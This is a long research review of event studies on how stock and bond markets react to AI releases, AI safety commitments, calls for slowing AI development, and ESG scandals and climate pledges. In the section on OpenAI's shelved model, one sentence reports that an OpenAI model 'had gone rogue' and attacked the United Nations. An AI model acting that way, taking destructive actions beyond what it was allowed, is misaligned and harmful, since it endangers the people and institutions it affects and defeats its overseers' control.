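Researchers have also looked for a price on AI risk in companies' own warnings. In *Does AI bring value to firms?*, Wang and Yen compared 518 American annual reports that mentioned AI between 1996 and 2021 with 518 similar ones that did not. Companies that also listed AI among their risks had share prices $13.85 higher than otherwise similar companies (t = 2.3), against a sample average of $44.63. For warnings about regulation and security, the difference was $35.34. Wang and Yen conclude that investors value companies' awareness of AI risks.

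Only 4.6% of the reports, about 48, listed an AI risk, and about 12 warned about regulation and security. A paragraph of warnings is also unlikely to add $35 to a $45 share. The difference more likely arose because the companies that wrote about AI regulation had more valuable AI businesses. The study compares price levels on the day after each report rather than price changes, so it can't separate the two explanations.

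### Days when AI shares swing together

Campos-Martins (2024), in *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, looked for AI risk without choosing the events in advance. She searched the prices of 15 American technology shares from 2004 to 2024 for days when many moved unusually far at once, in either direction. After removing shocks that affected every sector, she looked for news that could explain the largest that remained.

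The news she found was mainly about acquisitions, product launches and government policy rather than harm caused by AI. She acknowledges that matching news was hard to find, and some of the matches are doubtful. She links the second-largest shock, on 24 July 2020, to OpenAI's GPT-3 model and an EU policy document. A simpler explanation is that Intel's shares fell by about 16% that day after it announced a delay to its next generation of chips. The estimated measure of AI shocks also has almost no effect on Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, so it probably reflects general technology news more than AI risk.

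### Bond yields around model releases

Government bond yields could show whether investors take extreme outcomes from AI seriously. People who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save. They would lend only at higher interest rates, so yields should rise in either case. But higher rates affect every borrower, so they would not put a careless developer at a particular disadvantage.

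Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found the opposite. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term US government bond yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. MIT Sloan's summary of an earlier version reports that bond prices fell, but bond prices rise when yields fall.

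To test whether the fall in yields was due to chance, the researchers compared the releases with random dates in the same years. Over 15 trading days on either side of a release, the fall was significant even after correcting for the number of bonds tested (p = 0.04). A test that makes no assumption about how labs time their releases gave weaker evidence (p = 0.08). Over 30 days on either side, neither test was significant. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no clear pattern.

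In the simplest economic model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, either human extinction or unlimited abundance. The average release would have lowered that chance by about 0.1 percentage points a year. A change in the chance of extinction alone cannot explain the results. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds both worthless, so a change in its chance should not move their relative price, but that price did move at longer maturities.

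Good news about AI could also lower yields by making government debt safer. In the blog post *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than public spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. On this account, yields fell because investors became more optimistic about growth, the opposite of what the simplest model implies.

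The measured effect also depends on which releases a study includes. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 releases, 23 of them open models, which anyone could download and modify. Bond yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Investors may expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. But the technology is similar, so the opposite movements could also come from other news that coincided with the releases. Given these competing explanations, we cannot yet infer from bond yields whether investors think AI has become more or less dangerous.

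## Do share prices rise when companies promise to be careful with AI?

There is no good evidence that they do, mainly because hardly anyone has tested it. Researchers have run several event studies of companies announcing plans to use AI, but almost none of companies promising to restrain or oversee it. The main promises of 2023 and 2026 also came when other news was moving the same shares.

### How investors react to ordinary AI announcements

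A promise to be careful with AI is also an announcement about AI, so share-price reactions to AI investment announcements are a sensible baseline. *Impact of artificial intelligence investment on firm value* (2022) found the largest reported loss, across 119 announcements by 62 listed companies. Keil, Martin and Schiereck (2026), in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, found a much smaller loss across 526 announcements by large and medium-sized European companies. Kurter and Bhatti (2025), in *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, found a small, statistically insignificant gain across 138 announcements by 53 of Britain's largest companies.

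The last column gives the margin of error we would expect if each share's daily abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 1.5%.

| Study | Announcements | Window | Average abnormal return | Expected margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Impact of artificial intelligence investment on firm value* | 119 | Day of the news | −1.77% | ±0.27 points |
| Keil and colleagues | 526 | Three days | −0.176% | ±0.22 points |
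| Kurter and Bhatti | 138 | Day of the news | +0.114% | ±0.25 points |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the first result and the other two. The samples cover different countries and years, which may explain some of the gap. But Lui, Lee and Ngai reported the same 1.77% loss in an earlier version with only 67 announcements. If the larger sample contains the smaller one, the 52 added announcements must also have averaged a loss of almost exactly 1.77%, which would be quite a coincidence.

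Keil and colleagues describe the average loss they found as significant. For it to be significant at the 5% level, daily abnormal returns in their sample must have had a standard deviation of about 1.2% or less. That is plausible for established European companies, but slightly more variable returns would have made the result insignificant.

The studies also differ on which companies lose most. In the 2022 paper, companies with low credit ratings did worse, whereas Kurter and Bhatti found significant losses among companies with high ratings. The best guess for a large company is therefore anything from no reaction to a small loss. If a safety commitment doesn't move the share price, investors have treated it much like any other AI announcement.

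Individual reactions vary far more than these averages. Marcin Pietrzak studied 59 American company filings from early 2023 that mentioned ChatGPT, according to Mirova's *A trillion dollars race, how ChatGPT affects stock prices*. In 23 cases, the company's shares had a significant abnormal return on the day of the filing or the next day, when about six would be expected by chance. However, companies file these reports when they have important news, often quarterly results, so many of the reactions may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

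### Responsible-AI announcements

Companies have been publishing AI principles, appointing ethics boards and signing codes of conduct for about a decade, but there seems to be no published event study of how investors react to these announcements as a group.

The closest evidence comes from Keil and colleagues, who tested whether investors reacted differently when a company's AI announcement referred to European rules such as the AI Act. They found no significant effect. However, referring to rules is a much weaker signal than making a safety commitment, and the test may have missed a modest effect. If 50 of the 526 announcements mentioned the rules, the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about ±0.6 percentage points.

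*Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings* sorts mentions of AI in American annual reports from 2005 to 2018 into actionable, speculative and irrelevant ones. It concludes that investors can distinguish substantive AI projects from opportunistic talk, but it has no separate category for safety.

Fadare and Wang, in *Corporate Digital Responsibility Disclosure and Firm Value*, plan a test that is closer to the question. They are building a dictionary of terms companies use to write about digital responsibility. They will use it to score companies, then test whether higher-scoring ones lose less after data breaches and AI ethics controversies. If so, a reputation for care would work like insurance, and a study of share prices on the day of the promise could miss most of the benefit. The breach studies give little reason to expect a clear answer, since one of them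 found larger losses at companies with strong privacy policies.

If daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%, a direct test would need about 1,760 independent announcements for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1% gain in share prices, and about 200 for a 0.3% gain. Only a handful of AI developers are publicly traded, so the test would have to include many companies that merely use AI.

### Cheap promises and expensive ones

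Even a careless company can publish a list of principles at almost no cost, so investors learn little from the list and the share price should barely move.

Delaying a product costs money, but the share price could still rise or fall. Suppose a company worth $200 billion postpones a product for six weeks of extra testing, and the product would have earned $5 billion a year. The delay costs about $0.6 billion in profit, or 0.3% of the company's value. If the testing cuts the chance of a $10 billion failure from 10% to 4%, the company's expected losses also fall by $0.6 billion. The share price then doesn't move, even though investors have counted the full benefit of the testing.

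If a company delays an AI release as a precaution and its share price stays flat, a researcher can't conclude that investors ignored safety. To find out how much investors valued the precaution, the researcher would also need to know how much profit they expected the delay to cost.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary safety commitments. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their systems before release to find dangerous behaviour. The commitments were non-binding and applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The companies therefore gave up little by agreeing, because they did not have to withdraw or change any existing product.

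The Associated Press (2023) reported the agreement before American markets opened that Friday, so the event date is clear. Four of the seven companies had listed shares or a listed parent. Alphabet rose about 0.7%, Amazon hardly moved, Microsoft fell about 0.9% and Meta fell about 2.7%, while the S&P 500 was flat. On average, the four stocks fell 0.7%.

If the four shares' abnormal returns have a daily standard deviation of 1.5% and an average correlation of 0.3, the margin of error is about ±2 percentage points. The true effect could have been a gain of 1% or a loss of 2%.

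Other events make even that range hard to interpret. Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 index were preparing to sell some of their Microsoft and Amazon shares for a special rebalancing the following Monday. A three-day window would also include 20 July, when technology shares fell after disappointing results from Tesla and Netflix.

### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

The clearest market reaction to a statement about AI safety came in September 2026. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He warned of cyberattacks, bioterrorism, serious economic disruption and loss of control over AI systems, according to *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* (Tiarsmith, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed, though Altman added that slowing down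 did not mean stopping. No company announced any change to its plans.

On Monday, shares in chipmakers fell around the world. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), reported that the South Korean memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics closed down more than 6% and 4%, respectively. In New York, Nvidia fell 3.3%, AMD 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

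The rest of the American market did much better. The S&P 500 lost 0.5%, and more of its stocks rose than fell (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*). Among large technology companies, Alphabet rose almost 2% that morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, while Amazon fell 1.6% (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*).

There are several possible explanations:

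- **Lower demand for chips.** If AI progress slows, cloud companies may build fewer data centres. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that this would hurt chip suppliers far more than their customers, who could keep earning money from the data centres they already have.
- **New fear of AI.** Investors may have concluded that AI is more dangerous than they had thought, or that governments will regulate it more strictly.
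- **Other news about the economy.** The price of Brent crude oil came close to $110 a barrel that morning. The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week.
- **OpenAI's finances.** Altman had said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. That would delay money that the company might have spent partly on computing.
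- **A fall that had already begun.** Investors had been worrying for some time that AI shares were too expensive.

Each of the first three explanations predicts a different pattern across industries:

| Explanation | Chipmakers | Large cloud companies | Software companies that compete with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower AI progress and less spending on chips | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| Fear of disasters or strict regulation | Fall | Fall | Unclear |
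| Higher oil prices and interest rates | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| What happened on 14 September | Fell 3% to 5% | Mostly rose in the morning | Rose 5% to 8% |

The software figures are for Intuit, Adobe and Autodesk, Choe's examples of companies whose shares had fallen earlier over fears of competition from AI. Their gains are the best evidence that investors expected slower progress, because neither fear of AI nor higher interest rates would obviously help them. The moves in oil and bonds had also faded by the end of the day, when Brent was up 1% and the ten-year yield was only 0.02 percentage points above Friday's level.

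Lower expected chip demand is therefore the most plausible main cause, although some analysts thought investors were overreacting. The Chinese business site 财新网 reported in *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026) that the brokerage Bernstein had argued that a slowdown was not a pause, and that chip demand came more from running existing models than from training new ones. Luria himself doubted the companies would slow down.

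A modest change in expectations could have caused Nvidia to lose 2.8 percentage points more than the S&P 500. If a serious slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 28%, investors would have had to raise their estimate of its probability by only ten percentage points. President Trump also rejected the case for restraint that day, which may have limited the fall.

Tiarsmith reports that Nvidia had fallen 8.4% over the week to Monday morning. Only a little over 3 points of that came on Monday, so most of the fall happened before Amodei's essay. Some of the news had also come out the previous week, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. An event window that begins on Friday or Monday would miss any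 reaction to those statements.

The market slipped again on Tuesday, which Associated Press' *US stocks slip after oil prices and the bond market crank up the pressure* (2026) attributed to oil and bonds. By the following Monday, the S&P 500 was within 0.4% of its record, according to Associated Press' *Wall Street rallies after oil prices, bond yields ease* (2026). By 28 September, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index was 1.9% above its level before the essay. Technology shares as a whole had recovered, but the index is too broad to show whether the chipmakers had.

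The companies with the largest losses had made no safety commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares at the time. SpaceX, which owns xAI, fell 2%. That was 1.5 percentage points more than the market, a difference within the stock's normal daily variation. The episode suggests that an industry-wide slowdown would hurt chip suppliers' shareholders, but it doesn't show what would happen to the share price of a developer that slowed down.

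### Why many shares give only one observation

The fall in dozens of AI shares is weaker evidence than the same number of independent falls would be because, as in the data-breach samples, the companies' returns are correlated. Chipmakers' shares tend to move together even after subtracting the market's return. With a correlation of 0.5, four companies provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones, 20 provide as much as 1.9, and the total stays below two however many are added.

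Nvidia, AMD, Micron and Sandisk fell by an average of 3.8 percentage points relative to the S&P 500. Assuming a daily standard deviation of 2.5% for each share, the t-statistic is −3.1 if their returns are independent, well past the usual significance threshold, but −1.9 if their returns have a correlation of 0.5, just short of it. Even the second figure overstates the evidence, because journalists chose to report these four shares partly for the size of their falls.

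A better method is to combine all the chipmakers into one portfolio and compare its return that day with its returns on ordinary days. This gives a correct margin of error for the size of the fall. It still can't show what caused the fall, because Amodei's essay, the delay to OpenAI's listing and the news about oil all affected the portfolio on the same day.

Researchers can separate these causes only by studying more dates. If chipmakers' shares fell after each of 20 separate calls for slower development, bad economic news would be unlikely to have coincided with all of them. Researchers have the same problem whenever many companies make a promise together. For instance, Jory and Ngo's *Stock market response to the statement on the purpose of a corporation* studies 163 listed companies whose chief executives signed a pledge to serve all stakeholders, published on a single day in August 2019.

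### Benchmarks that contain the effect

Researchers often subtract an industry index's return, as well as the market's, from a company's return to remove the effect of news about the whole industry. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) explain in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* that this can distort the estimate when the event itself moves the index.

Nvidia's fall on 14 September shows how much the benchmark can matter. The table assumes that Nvidia normally moves one-for-one with each benchmark.

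| Benchmark | Benchmark's return | Nvidia's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −2.8% |
| Average of AMD, Micron and Sandisk | −4.7% | +1.4% |

A study that used the other chipmakers as its benchmark would report that Nvidia gained value from the call for a slowdown. The calculation would be correct, but it would show only that Nvidia lost less than its competitors, because subtracting their returns removes the loss that the researcher wanted to measure.

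The S&P 500 has the same problem to a lesser degree. If Nvidia makes up 8% of the index, its fall accounts for about half of the index's decline that day.

News about one company can cause the opposite error. In July 2020 Intel announced delays to its next generation of chips, and shares in its competitor AMD rose, so any index that included AMD was higher than it would otherwise have been. Johannesson and colleagues point out that the model would then predict too high a return for Intel and exaggerate its loss. The same could happen if an AI developer postponed a release and investors expected competitors to take its customers.

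They suggest leaving the affected companies out of the index, using only a broad market benchmark, or looking at price changes within the day. Each option has a drawback. A broad benchmark, for example, keeps the event's effect but also the effect of any unrelated chip news. A careful study should therefore report results for several benchmarks.

### OpenAI's shelved model and the September accord

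Two more safety announcements followed about two weeks after the sell-off. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The next day, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump.

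Shelving the model was an expensive precaution because OpenAI gave up the revenue it would have earned from the release. Investors also learned that the company's newest model had failed its tests. Even a perfect measurement of the share-price reaction would combine their reaction to the precaution with their reaction to the bad news.

OpenAI has no listed shares, and Nvidia would be a misleading proxy. Nvidia's shares rose 1.68% that day while the S&P 500 fell 0.77%, an abnormal gain of about 2.4%, but the company had just authorised another $150 billion of buybacks, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Treasury yields, oil prices jump* (2026). Dittman (2026), in *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI*, linked the market's fall partly to other news about OpenAI, an attack on the United Nations by one of its models that had gone rogue.

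SoftBank is a more direct proxy, but the Tokyo market closes before the American business day begins. If the report about GPT-6.1 Astra came out during the American day, SoftBank's shares could first react to it on 29 September. They could first react to the accord on 30 September, so a three-day window around either event would include both.

The accord required less of companies than the cancellation did, at least at first. Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Four of them, Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, were publicly traded or had a listed parent in September. The December announcement may be the better date to study because investors could react to a specific obligation with a deadline.

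A three-day window around the September signing would also include unrelated price movements on 28 September. Relative to the S&P 500, Meta fell about 4 percentage points that day after hiring another company's chief executive to run its business AI products, and SpaceX fell more than 1 point. These declines and Nvidia's gain are much larger than any plausible effect of a voluntary commitment.

### Anthropic's training delay

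On 30 November 2026, Anthropic became the first newly listed AI lab to announce an expensive precaution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei said the company would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The announcement should be easier to interpret than OpenAI's cancellation because it didn't reveal a failed test.

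In the same announcement, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. That pause had no fixed end date, so it could cost the company more than the training delay. A share-price reaction would reflect both decisions.

The likely effect of a six-week delay is also too small to detect. Even if Anthropic earned every dollar of its future profits six weeks late, its value would fall by about 1.2% (10% × 6/52), assuming investors require a 10% return. For a company worth $2 trillion, that is about $23 billion. The loss would be larger only if customers left for competitors during the delay.

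Anthropic's shares had traded for only six full days before the announcement, which gives five daily returns between closing prices. If those returns had a standard deviation of 4%, the margin of error for the next day's return would be about ±12 percentage points, or $240 billion, which is ten times the loss in the extreme case.

Researchers will eventually be able to estimate the shares' normal behaviour from trading after the announcement, but with the same standard deviation, the margin of error would shrink only to about ±8 points. Amazon and Alphabet both own part of Anthropic, but they are too large and diversified for their share prices to help.

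The safety benefit may also be small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. If investors agreed, the reduced risk of disaster would give them little reason to pay more for Anthropic's shares.

### Returns when companies release new models

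There is better evidence on how investors react when AI companies release models. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured weekly growth in AI use from January 2024 to April 2026 using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. They estimated how strongly each listed company's shares moved with that growth.

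When a leading lab released a model, shares in the most exposed companies beat shares in the least exposed by 1.7 percentage points over five days. After adjusting for standard risk factors, the difference was 0.9 points and statistically significant only at the 10% level. Releases by other developers had a weaker effect.

The most exposed companies also outperformed by 0.34 points a week when no leading lab released a model, so part of the 1.7 points is unrelated to releases. Across all weeks, the gap averaged 0.6 points a week, or about 37% a year if it continued. A gap that large probably reflects an unusual period in which investors kept raising their expectations of AI.

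*OpenAI's technological announcements* (Chou, Chen and He) found that AI-related shares in Taiwan beat those of similar companies around OpenAI's announcements, and that the gap grew over longer windows. The gap may have grown because investors reacted slowly, but AI shares were rising strongly in these years, and that trend would also widen the gap over longer windows.

Neither study measures how investors value the lab that releases the model. Retail was the most positively exposed industry in Borri and colleagues' data, so the gains went largely to companies that investors expect to benefit from using AI. Releases can also reduce the value of other companies. Johannesson and colleagues report that shares in the legal publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell in February 2026 after Anthropic introduced a tool for legal work. The rise in software shares on 14 September looks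 like the same effect in reverse.

These results suggest that investors in many companies gain when AI advances, and that some of them would lose from a delay. They can't show how much a single developer would lose by testing a model for longer, because labs usually release models when they think the models are ready. To estimate that loss, researchers would need to compare on-schedule releases with similar ones postponed for safety reasons, and there are still very few postponed releases to study.

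## How do markets react to ESG scandals and pledges?

On average, share prices fall slightly after bad environmental, social and governance (ESG) news, and they seem to rise slightly after specific promises to cut carbon emissions. Researchers have studied tens of thousands of ESG incidents and thousands of climate pledges. The largest sample of AI failures has only 120 events, and hardly any studies cover AI safety commitments. The ESG results give a rough idea of what researchers might find about AI once they have enough events.

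### Bad news in the largest sample

*Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) studied 44,859 news items from 2007 to 2020 about 2,309 companies listed in the United States. The items came from RepRisk, a data company that collects reports of problems such as pollution, fraud and dangerous working conditions. If a company had several incidents in one week, the sample includes only the most severe.

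Share prices fell by an average of 0.08% over three days (t = −3.8) and 0.12% over seven (t = −4.0). Because the sample is large, the margin of error on the three-day figure is about ±0.04 percentage points. Correlation between companies' returns widens it slightly, because about 13 incidents fall on an average trading day and their event windows overlap with those of neighbouring days. If abnormal returns have the average correlation of 0.012 that Maréchal and colleagues measured around data breaches, the three-day t-statistic shrinks to about −3.1, which is still significant.

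The $89.78 million loss in the paper's abstract is an average, although the abstract says "up to". It is the seven-day loss of 0.12% multiplied by the companies' average market value of $74.8 billion. Like the dollar figure for data breaches, it is right only if large and small companies lose the same percentage.

Some kinds of incident cost more than others:

| Type of incident | CAR[−1,+1] | CAR[−3,+3] |
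|---|---|---|
| Reported by an influential source | −0.14% | −0.19% |
| Reported by a minor source | 0.00% | −0.03% |
| More severe | −0.13% | −0.11% |
| Less severe | −0.05% | −0.13% |
| Financially material | −0.11% | −0.20% |
| Not financially material | −0.06% | −0.07% |
| Fraud | −0.41% | −0.70% |
| Environmental | +0.01% | −0.04% |

An incident counts as financially material here if it concerns an issue that a standard-setting body lists as important to investors in the company's industry. The difference in stock reactions between material and other incidents is borderline significant over seven days and insignificant over three. Severe incidents bring larger stock losses over three days, but that difference disappears over seven. The effect of media coverage is more consistent.

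Fraud had the largest effect of any issue in the study. Environmental incidents as a group had no effect, though the more severe ones lowered share prices by 0.18% over three days. As with AI failures, the differences seem to reflect how much an incident will cost the company, since fraud often leads to fines and lawsuits while much pollution costs the polluter little.

### Drug companies and social media

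*Market Perceptions of ESG Reputational Risk in the US Pharmaceutical Industry* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, 2026) used the same database to study 3,720 incidents at American drug companies between 2007 and 2023. The average abnormal return was −0.20% on the day of the news, and the average CAR over three days was −0.28%. The three-day figure has a margin of error of about ±0.14 percentage points, based on the spread of the returns.

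The median return on the day was only −0.05%, so a few very large falls account for most of the average loss. The largest was 56%. A one-day fall of that size at a drug company is more typical of a failed clinical trial than of bad publicity, so unrelated news may have affected the average. The shares had also lost 0.27% over the five days before the news came out, which could mean that some of it had leaked.

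The results for different types of incident at drug companies contradict those in the larger study. Neither severity nor the influence of the news source made a significant difference. Significant losses followed environmental incidents but not social or governance ones. Repeated incidents were followed by larger losses than new ones, whereas Muktadir-Al-Mukit found almost no difference. The drug industry may be unusual, but both studies classify incidents using the same company's ratings. These disagreements are a reason not to rely on any one study's ranking of which AI failures would cost the most.

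Nicolas, Desroziers and colleagues (2023), in *ESG Reputation Risk Matters*, tried to separate damage to a company's reputation from direct costs such as fines. They searched 114 million tweets about 100 of the largest American companies, from 2016 to early 2022, for days when negative tweets about ESG issues surged. To exclude the effect of real events, they dropped any surge within five days of an earnings release or a news report of an ESG controversy. For the remaining 665 surges, they report an average share-price fall of 0.29% on the day (t = −4.5). Environmental surges had no significant effect.

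The researchers divided each abnormal return by its normal standard deviation, so the 0.29 is probably a fall of 0.29 standard deviations, not 0.29%. Their two-day result confirms this because it equals the sum of the two daily results divided by √2, as it would for standardised returns but not for percentages. For a company whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%, the fall is about 0.4%.

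It is also unclear whether the tweets caused the fall. Many of the tweets came from searches for stock symbols, which investors use when they discuss a share. Investors post complaints about management when a share price drops, and three quarters of the surges concerned governance. Removing days with earnings or ESG news does not solve this, because prices also fall for many other reasons.

### Why older studies found larger losses

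Flammer (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, searched *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1980 to 2009 for reports on companies' treatment of the environment. After 156 reports of harmful behaviour, share prices fell by an average of 0.65% over two days, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. Krüger (2015), in *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth*, studied events that analysts at the rating firm KLD had recorded between 2001 and 2007. He found an average loss of 0.88% over 11 days for 1,542 negative events (t = −4.95).

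These losses are roughly ten times the one in Muktadir-Al-Mukit's sample. Capelle-Blancard and Petit (2019) studied about 33,000 ESG news items about the world's 100 largest companies from 2002 to 2010. According to Akyildirim and colleagues, that study found an average loss of about 0.1% after bad news, close to Muktadir-Al-Mukit's figure.

The results most likely differ because the studies selected events differently. A national newspaper or a rating analyst selects incidents that seem important, whereas an automated database also collects minor complaints. If one incident in ten costs shareholders 0.8% and the others cost nothing, the average loss is 0.08%. Both results could therefore be right. Most bad publicity may have no visible effect on the share price, while a minority of incidents cost shareholders close to 1%.

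Publication bias may also have raised the older estimates. Akyildirim and colleagues cite a 2021 review in which Capelle-Blancard and co-authors examined event studies of environmental accidents and other harmful events. The average loss across those studies was about 2%, but the median was about 0.6%.

AI incident databases are more like RepRisk than Krüger's hand-checked sample, because they too are built largely from press reports of incidents large and small. If AI incidents also lower share prices by 0.08% on average, and returns are as variable as in Muktadir-Al-Mukit's sample, a study would need about 25,000 independent incidents for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents, most of which did not involve a listed company. Researchers would probably learn more from a few hundred serious failures with carefully checked dates.

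### How share prices respond to green pledges

Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of good ESG news, *Corporate Green Pledges*. They define a green pledge as a company's new, clear and actionable commitment to significantly cut its direct greenhouse gas emissions. They used GPT-4 to search for such pledges in 44,605 environmental news articles about American companies from 2005 to 2023. The model picked out 6,862 articles, which yielded 7,166 pledges by 1,528 companies. Between 5,012 and 5,603 of these pledges had the share-price and company data the main tests required.

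The researchers compared each company's return on the day of its pledge with other companies' returns that day, rather than using a market model.

| Pledges | Average gain on the day | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All pledges | 0.14% to 0.21% | about ±0.07 points |
| Each company's first pledge | 0.33% to 0.34% | about ±0.20 points |

The ranges come from different versions of the test. Prices did not fall back over the next five trading days. For a company worth $20 billion, the gains equal about $27 million to $68 million. Share prices reflect costs as well as benefits, so a gain suggests that investors expected the pledge to be worth more to shareholders than it would cost them.

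GPT-4 applied the pledge label too broadly, though. Two research assistants checked a random sample of 1,000 articles and agreed with only 76 of the model's 143 pledge labels. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller. If the mislabelled articles had the same effect as other environmental news, the gain from a real pledge would be about 0.20% instead of 0.14%. Four newer models, most of them stricter, gave similar results.

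A larger concern is that shares also rose by 0.06% to 0.10% on days with environmental news that contained no pledge, so about half of the average gain may not come from the pledges themselves. The difference between pledges and other environmental news has a p-value of 0.02 to 0.07, depending on the version of the analysis. The difference is clearer for first pledges, with a gain of 0.32% against 0.06% (p = 0.01). When the researchers excluded pledges that coincided with other news about the company, the gain from first pledges fell to between 0.22% and 0.27%, and the lower figure is significant only at the 10% level.

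Investors may also have been reacting to news of investment, since about 88% of the pledge articles describe new investment, for example in renewable energy. A company that announces a large investment may be revealing that it has good projects and the money to pay for them. Bauer and colleagues think it more likely that pledges reduce the return investors require, because cleaner companies face less risk from climate regulation and appeal to investors who prefer green shares. They found no change in analysts' profit forecasts, which supports this view, but an effect this small could easily fail to show up in monthly forecasts.

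They also conclude that investors discount vague promises. Pledges with investment plans raised share prices by 0.15%, while the 0.04% gain for those with no details was not statistically significant. But there were only about 600 vague pledges, and the difference between the two groups is well within the margin of error, so the data are compatible with investors either ignoring vague pledges or treating both kinds alike.

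### Whether emissions fell afterwards

Five years after their first pledge, companies' emissions were an estimated 14% lower than if they had followed the same path as emissions at similar companies without a pledge. The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 27%. Bauer and colleagues' five alternative estimates, which use other statistical methods or leave out control variables, range from 5% to 10%, and only one is statistically significant. Some reduction is likely, but 14% is the highest of the six estimates.

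Bauer and colleagues do not claim that the pledges caused the reductions. A company that already plans to close a coal plant can announce a pledge at no extra cost, and its emissions will fall as promised. Whether the pledge caused the reduction doesn't matter to investors, who learn about the plan either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes that the reward for pledging will change what companies do.

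The companies that cut emissions the most did not always see the largest share price gains. Utilities and energy companies had the clearest reductions in emissions. Chemical companies had the largest share price gain of the 12 industries, 0.47% per pledge, but no significant fall in emissions.

A company can also cut its own emissions without reducing the total. Bauer and colleagues cite Berg and co-authors (2025), who found that companies often reduce their emissions by selling polluting assets, which the buyer may continue to run. They also cite Jiang and co-authors (2025), who found that the media rarely report missed targets. Companies have a reason to promise too much if investors reward pledges but seldom hear about missed targets.

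### Do investors welcome good news?

Earlier studies gave conflicting answers.

| Study | Good news studied | Average reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Flammer | 117 reports of environmentally friendly behaviour, 1980–2009 | +0.84% over two days |
| Krüger | 574 positive social and environmental events, 2001–2007 | No significant effect over 11 days; −0.47% over 21 days (t = −1.8) |
| Capelle-Blancard and Petit | Positive ESG news about 100 very large companies, 2002–2010 | No significant gain |
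| Bauer and colleagues | At least 5,012 green pledges, 2005–2023 | +0.14% to +0.21% on the day |

Margins of error partly explain the conflict. Krüger's 11-day estimate has a margin of about ±0.4 points, judging from his 21-day result, so he could not have detected a gain as small as the one Bauer and colleagues found. His 21-day result is harder to reconcile with theirs, but it is only weakly significant, and the longer window includes more unrelated news.

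The studies also differ in what they count as good news. Krüger's positive events include charitable donations and places in rankings of good employers, from which investors may learn little about future profits. He suggests that managers sometimes spend shareholders' money to improve their own reputations. As evidence, he found that investors reacted better to positive events at companies with high debt and little cash, where managers have less money to waste.

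Flammer's figure may be too high for a different reason. Newspapers have limited space for stories about recycling programmes and may be more likely to run one if the company's shares have just risen. She also found that the gains shrank over the 30 years she studied, while the losses after harmful behaviour grew. She attributes this to environmental care becoming the norm, so that investors no longer saw it as an advantage but did punish its absence. This would fit the lack of a reward in the two studies of the 2000s. It doesn't explain why Bauer and colleagues found gains in a sample whose pledges mostly date from after 2018, unless new climate policies had made emissions matter more to investors.

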